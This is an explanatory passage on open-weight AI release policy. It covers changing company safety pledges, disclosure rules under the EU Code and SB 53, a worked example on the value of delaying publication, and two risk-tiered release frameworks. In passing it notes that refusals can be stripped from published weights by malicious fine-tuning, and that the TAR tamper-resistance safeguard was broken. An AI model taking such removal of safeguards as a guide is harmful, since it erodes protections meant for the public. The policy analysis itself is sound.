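Companies also make their own commitments about safeguards, but even a prominent written promise may not bind a company when circumstances change. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This does not show that Anthropic weakened any filter on its hosted models.

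Companies can also change their promises about openness. AI Frontiers notes that Meta once described open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny", but later cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

Some rules allow companies to weaken their safety policies but require them to disclose the changes. Companies that sign the European Code must record how and why they revise their safety frameworks, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, and their reasons for it, within 30 days.

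Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot change them by changing its policy. The refusals in the original file are permanent, but so are the model's dangerous abilities, and the company can still put weaker safeguards in its next model.

Because publication is permanent, waiting is valuable if it reveals a danger. Suppose that publishing a model immediately is worth 10 to the developer, but there is a 10% chance that the model will cause harm of 60. Ignoring other benefits, the average value to society is 4. If a year of hosting would show whether the model is dangerous but reduce the gain from publishing to 8, waiting and publishing only if the model is harmless would raise that average to 7.2. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would still publish immediately, because its average gain would be 9.4, compared with 7.4 from waiting a year and then publishing regardless.

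### Two proposals for deciding what to release

Z.AI and Concordia AI's framework and *Beyond the Binary* both propose making openness depend on risk. Neither is law.

| | *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | *Beyond the Binary* |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the risk | Mainly the developer | Developers, using standards from AI safety institutes and other experts |
| When to publish openly | When risks are broadly acceptable, even from altered versions | When evidence shows that the release is safe enough |
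| Options for riskier models | Staged release, access for vetted researchers or restricted downloads | Downloads for approved researchers, or use in a controlled environment without the weights |
| What happens if risks are too high | The developer suspends release | The model may stay closed to most of the world |

The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model belongs in the green zone only if even its uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions pose an acceptable risk. A developer therefore cannot qualify a dangerous model for that zone by adding refusals that users can easily remove, though removing hazardous knowledge from the model could help. The framework sets lower limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for hosted ones. However, it leaves much of the judgement to developers, which may profit from being lenient.

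Özcan and colleagues want outside institutions to set the standards, which would reduce this conflict of interest. They compare restricted downloads to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access under security rules. Restricted downloads would let more people study a powerful model, but one leaked copy would have the same effect as publishing it.

They also recommend investing in technical safeguards such as TAR, which they call promising, although Qi and colleagues had already broken it in 2024. They warn that developers may not use such protections without stronger incentives. Under the framework, developers who used them would be allowed to publish models that would otherwise stay restricted. Granting that permission would require a convincing test of durability, which the framework lists as an unsolved problem.
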